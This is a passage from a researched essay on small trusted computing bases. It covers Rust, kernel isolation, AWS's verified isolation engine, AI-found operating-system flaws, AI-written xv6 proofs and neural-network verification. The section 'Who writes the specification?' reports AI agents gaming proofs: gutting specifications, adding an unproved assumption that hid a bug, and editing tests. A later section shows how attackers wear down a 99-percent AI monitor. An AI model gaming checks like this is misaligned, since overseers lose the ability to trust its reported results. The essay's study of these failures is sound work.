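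### Memory-safe languages

Most operating systems are written in C and C++, which let a program write past the end of a block of memory or keep using a block after freeing it. Rust, a newer language for the same kind of work, prevents nearly all such errors. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each block of memory and rejects code that might use a block after it is freed. Rust programs also check array bounds as they run. Code that deals directly with hardware sometimes needs to bypass these rules, and programmers must mark the code that does so as "unsafe". About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is marked this way.

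Google mainly writes new code in Rust and leaves the old code in place. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. According to Vander Stoep, these flaws made up more than 70 percent of all Android flaws in 2019, and their share fell below 20 percent in 2025.

Vander Stoep also compares flaws per line. Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw, the one in the image decoder, in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The rate for Android's C and C++ was about 1,000 per million, 5,000 times higher. An estimate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, but even the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times lower than for C and C++. A bigger problem is that people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code, though this probably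 explains only a small part of so large a gap.

Rust does not seem to slow Google's developers down either. They spend about 25 percent less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ ones, and they roll back medium and large changes about a quarter as often. This matters for the vendors' position because Rust greatly improves security without taking features away from customers.

Rust has made less progress inside kernels. Linux has accepted Rust code since version 6.1 in December 2022, but nearly all of the kernel is still in C. Android's version of Linux 6.12 was its first to include a production driver in Rust. In December 2025, the Linux developers agreed that Rust was no longer an experiment, and they issued their first CVE entry for Rust code the same month. The flaw was in an unsafe section of a driver, where two threads could alter the same list at once, which could corrupt memory and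 crash the machine.

Microsoft moved graphics code into the Windows kernel in the 1990s and has since rewritten part of it in Rust. In 2025 the security company Check Point reported finding a flaw in the Rust code by fuzzing. A malformed image made the code try to access an element past the end of an array, and Rust's bounds check halted the kernel. An attacker could therefore crash the computer, whereas the same mistake in C might have given them control of it.

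Memory-safe languages do not prevent a program from giving a file to someone who shouldn't have it. More than four-fifths of the Android flaws in 2025 had nothing to do with memory safety.

### Schell's objection

Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had proposed the security kernel, argued in 1979 that finding and fixing flaws never shows that none remain. His objection applies to fuzzing as much as to the tiger teams of the 1970s. A fuzzer also has almost no chance of triggering a well-made trap door.

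The cycle of patching and new discoveries that Tinto criticised in 1992 still occurs. *Microsoft Defender Falls Into a Patch-and-Bypass Cycle* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a researcher's claim that an attack called ShieldCrash bypasses Microsoft's latest fix to Defender, its security product. ShieldCrash followed two related attacks, RoguePlanet and ShieldBreak.

Vendors can argue that security is also a matter of probability. Suppose that taking over a phone requires three flaws, one in an image decoder, one in the sandbox and one in the kernel, and that an attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding each. The chance of finding all three is 0.5³, or 1 in 8. If better code reduces each chance to 10 percent, the chance of finding all three falls to 1 in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the three searches are independent and that no single flaw exposes the kernel directly. Vander Stoep similarly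 argues that having fewer flaws makes every other defence more effective, because attackers combine flaws to get past defences.

This answers a different question from Schell's. It gives a reason to think that this year's phone is harder to attack than last year's, which is what most buyers want to know, but it does not help someone who must be sure that a well-funded opponent has no way in. Vander Stoep similarly concedes that the code analysis, mitigations, sandboxing and patches Google relied on before Rust were essential but provided "insufficient assurance".

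### Moving security products out of the Windows kernel

Vendors can also remove some code from the kernel without redesigning the rest. After the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, Microsoft began working with security companies to let their products run in user mode. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview for July 2025, and the company released the finished Windows endpoint security platform for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

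Microsoft's *What's next* explains that, on this platform, Windows itself collects events from the file system, running programs, the registry (its database of settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks the kernel's resources. Windows passes these events to the security product, which runs as an ordinary program and can have Windows block an action. Windows also has mechanisms to recover if a faulty product or rule causes trouble during startup.

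Eight companies have announced products that use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release theirs by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI plan to follow in the first half of 2027, when Microsoft will also offer a preview version of Defender that uses it. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the change as a partial transition. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its existing kernel protection, so the Falcon driver is unlikely to disappear.

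Microsoft is also restricting which drivers Windows will load. Since the early 2000s, Windows had accepted drivers signed under an older programme that did not require Microsoft's current tests. The new rules, described in *The Windows Driver Policy*, require a driver to have passed Microsoft's certification or to be on a list of reputable older drivers. On each computer, the policy begins with a trial period in which Windows records the drivers it would block but still loads them. The rules should keep out some malicious and badly tested drivers, but they would not have prevented the CrowdStrike failure, because Falcon's driver was certified.

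A security product moved out of the kernel can still block programs and may still see private files, so it may remain in the TCB.

### Small cores beneath large systems

The Windows kernel would be far too large to verify even without other companies' drivers. Some vendors have therefore put a smaller layer beneath the operating system, as Digital did with VMS. This layer, formerly called a virtual machine monitor, is now called a hypervisor.

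Modern processors help by translating memory addresses twice. The operating system controls the first set of translation tables, and only the hypervisor can change the second. If the hypervisor leaves a page of memory out of the second set, the operating system cannot reach that page, even if an attacker controls its kernel.

Windows separates some security functions from its ordinary kernel using what Microsoft calls virtualisation-based security. The hypervisor runs a small "secure kernel" beside the ordinary one, with its own memory. Windows uses it to store the secrets that prove a user's identity to other computers, and to decide which memory pages may contain kernel code, so an attacker who breaks into the ordinary kernel cannot simply add new instructions to it. That attacker can still read the user's open files, record a password as the user types it, and change the kernel's data,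 such as its record of which user a program belongs to. The hypervisor and secure kernel together are also not very small. Researchers who set out to verify the hypervisor in 2009 counted about 100,000 lines of C, and Microsoft added the secure kernel later.

Android's version is protected KVM, or pKVM. According to *Relaxed virtual memory in Armv8-A (extended version)* (2022), pKVM begins as part of Linux. While the phone starts, Linux hands over the processor's hypervisor mode to pKVM and then runs as its guest. Other guests can then keep their memory private from Linux. Ordinary Android apps still run under Linux, so an attacker who controls Linux can read their data. Linux also decides which guest runs when, so the attacker can stop a protected guest from running. The paper describes pKVM without giving a line count, but says the code is small enough for researchers to examine every place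 where it manages the processor's cache of address translations.

In August 2025, pKVM received a certificate at level 5 of SESIP, a European standard for testing the security of connected devices. The levels run from self-assessment at level 1 to rigorous evaluation at levels 4 and 5 (SecurityWeek, *Google Says Android pKVM Earns Highest Level of Security Assurance*). The testing company DEKRA evaluated pKVM, and the certification body TrustCB granted the certificate (DEKRA, *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices*, 2025). At level 5, evaluators judge whether the system can resist skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge.

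Google's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* says that device makers will have to use isolation that meets the same standard for some security functions. Google calls pKVM "verifiably secure", but it describes expert analysis and attempted break-ins rather than a proof like seL4's. The analysis and break-in attempts are far better evidence than a vendor's own assurances, but Schell's objection still applies to them.

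Apple uses a separate processor, the Secure Enclave, which is on the same chip as the main one and runs Apple's version of the L4 microkernel. Apple does not publish a line count. Some Mac programs store the keys for logging in to remote computers in the Enclave. As Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* points out, an attacker with root access cannot copy such a key but can ask the Enclave to use it. Unless the Enclave first requires the user's consent, the attacker can log in to the same computers as the owner while they control the Mac.

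### Amazon's verified core

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has come closest to the original doctrine. It rents out virtual machines, and many customers may share one physical computer. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to the virtual machines' memory, processor registers and devices. The rest of the AWS hypervisor must go through it and cannot read customers' data directly. AWS made the component available on all its machines with Graviton5 processors in June 2026.

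AWS wrote the engine in Rust and designed it for verification from the start. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs, up from 260,000 in the team's 2025 announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*. Saidi calls the engine itself "minimalist" but doesn't give its size.

The proofs show that the covered operations match their specification and that one virtual machine cannot alter another's private data. To prove confidentiality, the team compares two imagined runs of the system that differ only in one customer's secrets. No secrets have leaked if an observer outside that customer's machine can tell the runs apart only through information that the policy allows the machine to release.

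The proofs cover the main operations for creating, running and shutting down a virtual machine. They do not yet cover managing attached devices or most interrupt handling, so a flaw there could still break the isolation. They also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly, whereas the seL4 team separately checked the compiled seL4 code.

AWS relies on other measures to prevent leaks through shared hardware. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, two customers' machines never share a processor core, although some can use the same part of the outermost cache at different times. Unmitigated Risk argues that no isolation in the cloud can withstand a determined operator, because the operator owns the hardware and has physical access to it.

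### What happens inside the compartment

Each of these cores enforces a boundary, but most of what users care about happens on one side of it. AWS can prove that one customer's virtual machine cannot read another's memory. But if a customer's web shop has a flaw that lets any visitor download the list of orders, a visitor can do so without crossing any boundary that AWS enforces.

AWS also offers enclaves, isolated virtual machines for especially sensitive work, but they run ordinary Linux, which is itself too large to verify. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises customers to treat the takeover of any component inside an enclave as a takeover of the whole enclave. Moving a large application into an enclave protects it from the rest of the system but not from its own flaws.

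A more secure design divides the application and puts the important decisions inside the small parts. Unmitigated Risk describes a service built this way to issue digital certificates, which confirm the identity of a computer or a person. One enclave receives requests, another issues certificates, and a separate hardware device holds the signing keys. The issuing enclave rechecks the evidence for each request itself, so an attacker who takes over the first enclave still cannot obtain a certificate for a false request.

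This works because the rule for issuing a certificate is precise enough to write down and check. Writing such a rule is much harder for an email program that must send only what its owner means to send. A small core can keep other programs away from the owner's mail, but it cannot check whether the owner wanted the email program to send a particular message.

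## Does AI change the cost of carrying large trusted code?

Owners of large kernels could tolerate thousands of faults partly because finding a useful one took rare skill and a lot of time. Dino Dai Zovi, a security researcher, argues that AI removes this protection. According to Unmitigated Risk, he reasons that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, then code that attackers can reach and the system doesn't need becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability. He concludes that defenders should prioritize shrinking that code and the TCB. Unmitigated Risk adds that an owner who could once put off the clean-up for five years may now have six months.

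The multiplier in this argument is an assumption, and defenders can use the same tools. But a good deal of evidence about both sides has appeared since April 2026.

### What AI has found in operating systems

That month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the network if they ran OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The model also wrote a working attack on FreeBSD that gave someone without an account full control of a file server. On Linux, according to Anthropic, it combined several flaws, since patched, to turn an ordinary user's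 access into complete control. Red Hat reports that an Anthropic researcher had found a 23-year-old Linux flaw with an earlier model a few days before the announcement.

Each copy of the model received a program's source code, one file to concentrate on and a request to find a vulnerability, and it could run the program to test suspected flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, or about $20 each, and produced several dozen other findings. Because the search goes file by file, its cost should grow roughly in proportion to the amount of code. But an attacker can stop at the first usable flaw, while a defender has to pay for the whole search and fix everything it finds.

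Anthropic sells these models, so outside checks matter. Anthropic (2026) reports that security firms it hired had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94 percent, though the confirmed findings include known bugs and some that the developers don't intend to fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was less impressed. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports one low-severity vulnerability and about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Curl has hundreds of thousands of lines, so a program doesn't have to be tiny for such a model to find few flaws in it. But other people and tools had already searched curl thoroughly, including another company's AI system a few months earlier.

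Small code without a proof of correctness can also have serious flaws. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes a serious one in Firecracker, a deliberately minimal virtual machine monitor that Amazon wrote in Rust. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw of the same kind in an unnamed memory-safe monitor. The flaw was in code marked "unsafe" and let a guest write to the host's memory, but Mythos could not turn it into a working attack.

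The same list has two findings in Linux, two in FreeBSD and none in seL4 or any other verified kernel. This is weak evidence for verification, because Anthropic withholds flaws until their disclosure period ends and nobody appears to have published an AI search of seL4. The nearest test was of CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Researchers quoted on the seL4 project's page about its proofs spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code, using a tool that generated random programs. By early 2011 it was the only compiler they had tested in which the tool could find no such error. A model that reads the source code might do better.

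### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company also keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared with November's.

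| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 percent, while the backlog tripled. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it. But by November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and only 13 percent had reached a maintainer. VulnCheck, a security company, had put that share at 9.8 percent in September. A high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fix their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws with a publicly available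 model.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the end, as they did from fuzzers, but only after a transition that "may be tumultuous". In the slides for *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure* (2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argues that software can be wrong in only a limited number of ways that help an attacker, so defenders will eventually gain a permanent advantage. He expects this to take longer in critical infrastructure. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, objects that AI helps only those defenders who can handle the findings and ship the fixes. AI does not isolate systems, retire old ones or install patches.

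Clinton's argument depends on developers removing flaws faster than they add them, which is uncertain for Linux because it is still growing quickly. Developers also can't easily tell when no flaws remain. Mozilla found 271 in Firefox 150 with Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous model. A search that finds nothing may therefore mean only that the model can't find the flaws that remain, much as Tinto said of human testers. Dai Zovi's conclusion looks right for systems that their owners patch slowly or not at all.

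### Rewriting old code

AI also reduces the work of replacing code. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported its roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days.

Bun's port to Rust casts doubt on older estimates of how much work a migration takes, such as the 5,000 person-years that deterred Huawei from rewriting Linux's drivers. If agents could do even part of that work, one of the main practical obstacles to microkernels would shrink. Bun is not an operating system, though, and a port to Rust does not by itself make the trusted code smaller or prove it correct. Drivers are harder to port than Bun because engineers have to test each one on its device, but they may also become much shorter. An Ethernet driver from Heiser's group for LionsOS has 569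 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775.

AI can also make the TCB larger, because a vendor that can add features easily has less reason to leave them out. *OSFoundry* (2026) describes agents that built a complete operating system from written specifications and later added a graphical interface. The system starts up and passes its functional tests, but nobody has proved anything about it.

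### Proving a Unix kernel correct

The best evidence that AI can verify systems code comes from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). The two MIT professors verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel they use for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and, unlike seL4, includes a file system, device drivers and the usual Unix system calls. Its developers had not designed it for verification.

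Claude agents wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq accepted or rejected them. The two researchers chose the overall method and the main abstractions but did not need to read the proofs. The proofs came to about 1.6 million lines, including generated files. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, not counting the cost of rented computers.

Under their main theorem, if the user types "echo hello world", the screen may show only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. Similar statements cover several other commands and the survival of files across a restart. These guarantees require the kernel to start programs correctly, keep their memory separate and recover its files after a power failure. The proof covers every order in which eight processor cores, the disk and the interrupts might act, whereas seL4's current proof covers only one core.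 Their proof also applies to the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. One bug meant that two programs deleting and creating files at the same moment could make the kernel lose track of a disk slot until the next restart. Another meant that the processor could run instructions left over from an earlier program.

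The theorem limits what the system may print but does not guarantee that it will ever print anything. A version of xv6 could also satisfy the theorem and still leak data between programs. The seL4 team has proved that its kernel prevents such leaks on some processors.

Huawei had given up on completely verifying HongMeng because the code changed too quickly. AI made a large difference in keeping proofs up to date with changing code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to update their proofs for 26 new versions of xv6. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts from the researchers. The slowest took 12 hours because the new version added a check to the code, which required a change to the specification. However, these changes were small compared with those in a new release of Linux.

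Other projects suggest that xv6 is not a fluke:

- *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave whole lemmas to an ordinary coding agent and got better results than from systems built specially for proving theorems.
- Zhang et al. (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, applied language models to theorems from seL4's own proofs, where people had already written the definitions and many supporting lemmas.
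- Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, directed a few agents for five weeks to produce a verified compiler, a small system to run programs, and a processor design that he sent for manufacture.

### How large a kernel can people now verify?

If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on all 102 days, they spent 0.56 person-years on xv6, about one-fifteenth of the time per line that the first seL4 proof took. The comparison is rough because the two projects proved different things and the xv6 team could build on newer tools, including an existing formal model of the processor.

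The table extends the xv6 figure to larger kernels, assuming first that effort grows linearly with size and then that it grows quadratically, as Heiser states.

| Kernel | Size | Person-years, in proportion | Person-years, as the square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Digital's VAX security kernel | 48,785 statements | 4 | 30 |
| Core of HongMeng | 90,000 lines | 8 | 100 |
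| Linux (2018) | 26 million lines | 2,200 | 8.5 million |

In the 11 person-years that seL4 took, a team could verify about 130,000 lines under the first assumption but only about 30,000 under the second, because there twenty times the effort verifies a kernel only about 4.4 times as large (the square root of twenty).

Nobody has measured which assumption fits work by AI agents. The square law comes from proofs that people wrote by hand, and agents are cheap enough to run in large numbers. The scarce resource in the xv6 project was the researchers' attention. They typed 6,058 prompts, and the long ones mostly told the agents which abstractions to use. The amount of guidance needed may grow more with the number of different ideas in a kernel than with its length, and Linux is very long and contains a great many ideas.

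Kernels of tens of thousands of lines, such as Digital's, now look feasible to verify, while Linux as a whole still does not. On balance this strengthens the case for a small core, because unverified code has become more dangerous to carry and designers can build more useful systems within the limit of what they can prove. They can also verify larger systems by dividing them into parts. Most components of a typical LionsOS system have fewer than 500 lines, and because seL4 isolates them, engineers can verify each one separately. Heiser expects engineers to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027.

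### Who writes the specification?

A proof checker checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is worth proving. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) lists ways an AI agent might cheat, such as weakening a specification until it is trivial, inserting a command that skips part of a proof, or editing the tests. Software can catch some of these. The paper relies on human review and testing to check the specification, and states that it cannot prove the specification correct.

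Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran into several of these problems. Early in the project, agents changed function specifications to make them easier to prove, sometimes leaving them with almost no content. One agent, unable to prove a file-system function, altered the kernel and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug it had not noticed. Near the end, the researchers learned that their theorem about surviving crashes did not show that any file survived, because it assumed that the machine always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk. Rocq had accepted the proof because it was valid. An agent had recorded the problem in the project's notes, but neither researcher had read that far.

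People don't need to read most of the 1.6 million lines, because a mistake in an intermediate specification would usually make the final proof fail. But they do have to check the final theorem and every definition it uses. For the theorem about the screen, that is 4,627 lines, not counting the 21,212-line model of the processor. Of those 4,627 lines, 1,591 state what the system may do. They cover a handful of simple commands and are a quarter as long as the kernel itself.

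The description of the hardware can be wrong too. The researchers found an error in the official model of the RISC-V processor when they could not complete a proof about memory. They also ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a simulated processor and a real circuit board, and found 35 differences from their model of the whole machine. Many were harmless, but in one case the emulated disk could reorder requests, while the model's disk always handled them in order. The researchers had to correct the model and redo part of the proof.

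Another difficulty is that old interfaces often have no simple description. When a program uses the Unix call for opening a file, xv6 follows the path one directory at a time, and other programs can rename or delete things along the way. It may therefore open a file that was never at that path. The specification has to describe each step separately, rather than say that the call opens whatever is at the given path.

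Somebody also has to decide which behaviour is a mistake. In xv6, a request to stop process zero, which doesn't exist, marked an unused slot so that some later program would die as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal rules, but the researchers called it a bug because it looked absurd when they wrote it down, and they changed it. They also removed a debugging feature that would have been awkward to verify.

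They could do this because few people depend on xv6. Linux's developers would first have to find out whether any program relied on the odd behaviour. A specification that includes every such quirk becomes nearly as long and obscure as the code, but if it leaves them out, a kernel can satisfy it and still break customers' programs. An agent can list the cases and draft both versions, but the choice between them depends on what users need, which the source code does not record.

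## Can a large neural network be analysed like a trusted component?

Kaashoek and Zeldovich could decide what each part of xv6 ought to do because people had written every line for some purpose. Nobody writes a neural network this way. A short program runs the network, and engineers can audit it easily because it mostly multiplies and adds. But millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, determine what the network does. During training, a computer adjusts these parameters in small steps until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples.

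A neural network is made of neurons. In a common design, called ReLU, a neuron multiplies each input by a parameter and adds up the results, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs of 2 and 3 and parameters of 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2, so the neuron outputs 0. Neurons form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A language model is a large network that takes text as input and calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly but not why it leads to the behaviour they see. This makes it hard to certify that a model is safe.

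### When a network belongs to the TCB

A network belongs to the TCB if a wrong output alone can break the security policy. A network that unlocks a door when it recognises an employee's face is in the building's TCB, but one that suggests captions for holiday photos is not. The Claude agents that wrote the xv6 proofs were also outside the TCB, because Rocq would have rejected an invalid proof.

Under the National Research Council's rule, everything the network depends on belongs in the TCB too, including the training data, the training program and the people who chose or labelled the examples. Like compilation, training turns material people can read into numbers they can't. Someone who can alter the training data or the training process may therefore be able to hide a trap door in a network, as Thompson did with a compiler. Language models learn from huge amounts of public web text, so strangers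 supply part of their TCB.

The seL4 team could check the compiler's output against the C code. A neural network's parameters can't be checked this way, because no source code defines what they should do. The training examples specify the right answer only for particular inputs.

### A monitor that is right 99 percent of the time

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues argue that the TCB of an AI agent is probabilistic and opaque. The language model is a central part of that TCB, but it can produce different outputs from the same prompt, and nobody can fully explain any of them. Traditional defences rely on components that behave predictably. For example, a processor's ban on running instructions from data memory would be a poor basis for security if it worked only most of the time.

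Their example is a reference monitor that denies unauthorised access 99 percent of the time. An attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

A better monitor only delays the attacker. If a monitor stops 99 percent of attempts, the attacker has an even chance of getting through within 69 attempts. Raising the rate to 99.99 percent increases that number to about 6,900, which a program may be able to make in an afternoon.

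Real attempts are not independent. If the monitor always gives the same answer to the same request, an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. The system can also lock out an account after three refusals, which limits the attacker to about a 3 percent chance per account. But an attacker can learn from each refusal, or practise on a private copy of the model. The 99 percent is also an average over the inputs that testers chose, while an attacker chooses the inputs most likely to fail. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that search and optimisation techniques can efficiently find inputs that look harmless but cause a violation.

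A model's unpredictable errors are a bigger problem than its randomness. A vendor can remove most of the randomness by setting the model to always pick the likeliest token, but the model will still be wrong on some unknown set of inputs. Security engineers already accept some chance of failure elsewhere. For example, cryptographers can show that any guess at a random 128-bit key has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right. For a network, engineers have only a measured failure rate, with no bound on how much an attacker could increase it. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it "perhaps impossible" to build provable defences on such a TCB. Whether it is possible depends on whether anyone can find such a bound by analysing the network itself.

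### Proving properties of a network

To verify a network, engineers specify a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for all of them. A typical condition is local robustness. They take a photo that the network classifies correctly, allow every pixel to change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, and try to prove that no such change alters the answer.

A ReLU neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero, so a verifier could in principle check each combination of these two cases separately. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that no fast method works for every network unless one exists for a whole class of hard problems. One of these is 3-SAT, which involves finding true or false values that satisfy every condition in a list, where a condition might be "A or not B or C".

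*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks that encode such puzzles, with one neuron for each condition and two for each variable. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron for the condition above can compute ReLU(B − A − C), which is 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. The two neurons for each variable detect values between 0 and 1, which don't count as solutions. A verifier that determines whether all these neurons can output 0 at once has solved the puzzle.

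This result concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out verifying useful networks. Four of the tools in the competition solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. Verifying ordinary software is even harder in the worst case, since no method can work for all programs, but the seL4 team verified a kernel they had designed for that purpose.

Most of the leading tools avoid checking every combination by calculating a range for each neuron. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each output *x*, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a tool that uses only the range of each neuron calculates a result between −1 and 1. If it splits the input range in half and treats each half separately, the calculated range shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. More splitting gives tighter ranges but takes more time. Better tools also track how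 neurons depend on one another, but they still lose some precision at each layer.

The table shows four of the networks in the 2026 competition.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | ten rules about the advice, over 45 networks | all 186 cases settled |
| safeNLP, which sorts sentences for a chatbot | 4,000 | rewording a sentence does not change its class | all 1,080 cases settled |
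| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | tiny pixel changes do not alter the class | 123 of 200 cases proved |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | changes to between one pixel and all of them do not alter the class | all 18 cases proved |

When researchers first attempted the ACAS Xu cases, some took days and some never finished. Several tools now settle all 186 cases within a limit of about two minutes each. The property being checked was false in 47 of them.

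VGGNet-16 is the largest network in the competition, but the vision transformers are more relevant to language models, which use the same basic design. The test's organisers cut these transformers to two or three layers so that verifying them would be feasible. The resulting networks classify only about 60 percent of images correctly on a standard ten-category benchmark, where ordinary networks exceed 95 percent. The largest open language models have trillions of parameters, more than ten million times as many as these transformers.

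One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer cases, but the figure of 123 from the competition's overall winner is safer. The test leaves out most cases in which the property is known to be false, so it would rarely expose a mistaken proof, and the organisers recorded ten incorrect or unsupported answers from ACT on other tests. They recorded 94 such answers from another tool, NeuralSAT. Anyone who relies on a verified network therefore has to trust the verifier too. The seL4 and xv6 proofs avoid most of this problem because a separate program checks each step. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require network verifiers to produce similar proofs.

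AI has made these verifiers easier to write. Vibecheck, which came second, took two researchers two months to write with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled nearly as many cases as the winner, but it did not extend verification to much larger networks.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report an image classifier that was correct on 83.5 percent of test images. For 66 percent of the images, a tool could prove that it stayed correct when each pixel changed by up to 2/255. When the developers trained a network of the same design to withstand changes of up to 8/255, it was correct on only 57 percent, and the tool could produce proofs for 35 percent. Developers who do this give up correct answers, whereas the designers of Multics and the VAX kernel gave up features so that people could analyse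 the rest.

### What the proofs leave out

The safeNLP network shows a difficulty that faster tools would not solve. Its designers wanted a chatbot to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine, however they phrase the question. They used a language model to convert each sentence and many rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, treated each list as a point, and drew the smallest box containing those points. They then used the tools to try to prove that a small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. It did so in 418 of the 1,080 cases but not in the other 662.

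Neither answer shows whether the chatbot is safe. A box can contain points that match no real sentence, so some of the 662 failures may never occur. It can also leave out a rewording that nobody thought of. The proof covers only the 4,000 parameters of the small network, not the language model that produces the numbers. If that model converts a hostile sentence into the wrong numbers, the verified network will classify the wrong input, so the language model stays in the TCB.

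Local robustness is also a weak specification. It guarantees that small changes to the input won't change the answer, but not that the answer is right. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could write down what a few simple xv6 commands are allowed to do, but nobody has a comparable definition of a fraudulent email or a dangerous request, which is usually why developers use a network for such tasks.

### Turning explanations into proofs

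Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained network produce its behaviour. Understanding how a network works might let researchers prove things about it without checking every case. Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

Suppose such a network reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A brute-force proof of its accuracy would run it on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, combinations. But if researchers discover that one part finds the largest number and another copies it to the output, they can prove a minimum accuracy by checking each part separately, which covers many combinations at once. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the proof also tests the researchers' explanation of the network, since a better explanation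 gives a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. No explanation accounts for everything a network does. The proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out causes the largest possible error, and these assumed errors add up from one step to the next. The guaranteed accuracy may therefore be far below the true accuracy, even for a network that works well.

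Later projects extended compact proofs to networks that do modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks) and similar operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing the proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. AI agents might help write them, as they did for xv6, but the compounding errors would remain. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that compact proofs and a related method, which uses verifiers to find provably correct explanations, still work only on small models.

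Even a successful compact proof would give only part of what a TCB needs, because it guarantees only how often the network is right over a given range of inputs. If a proof showed that a monitor is right on 99 percent of requests, an attacker could still look for the other 1 percent.

Two projects have produced results for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, by making much narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to show that the model's predicted next token stays the same when the numbers representing its input change by up to 0.002. It certified this for 20 of 50 samples. The method multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor of 2, because a smaller factor had allowed some false certificates. Random tests found no false certificates with the larger factor, but they do not prove that there are none. Replacing one word with another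 would also normally change the numbers by much more than 0.002.

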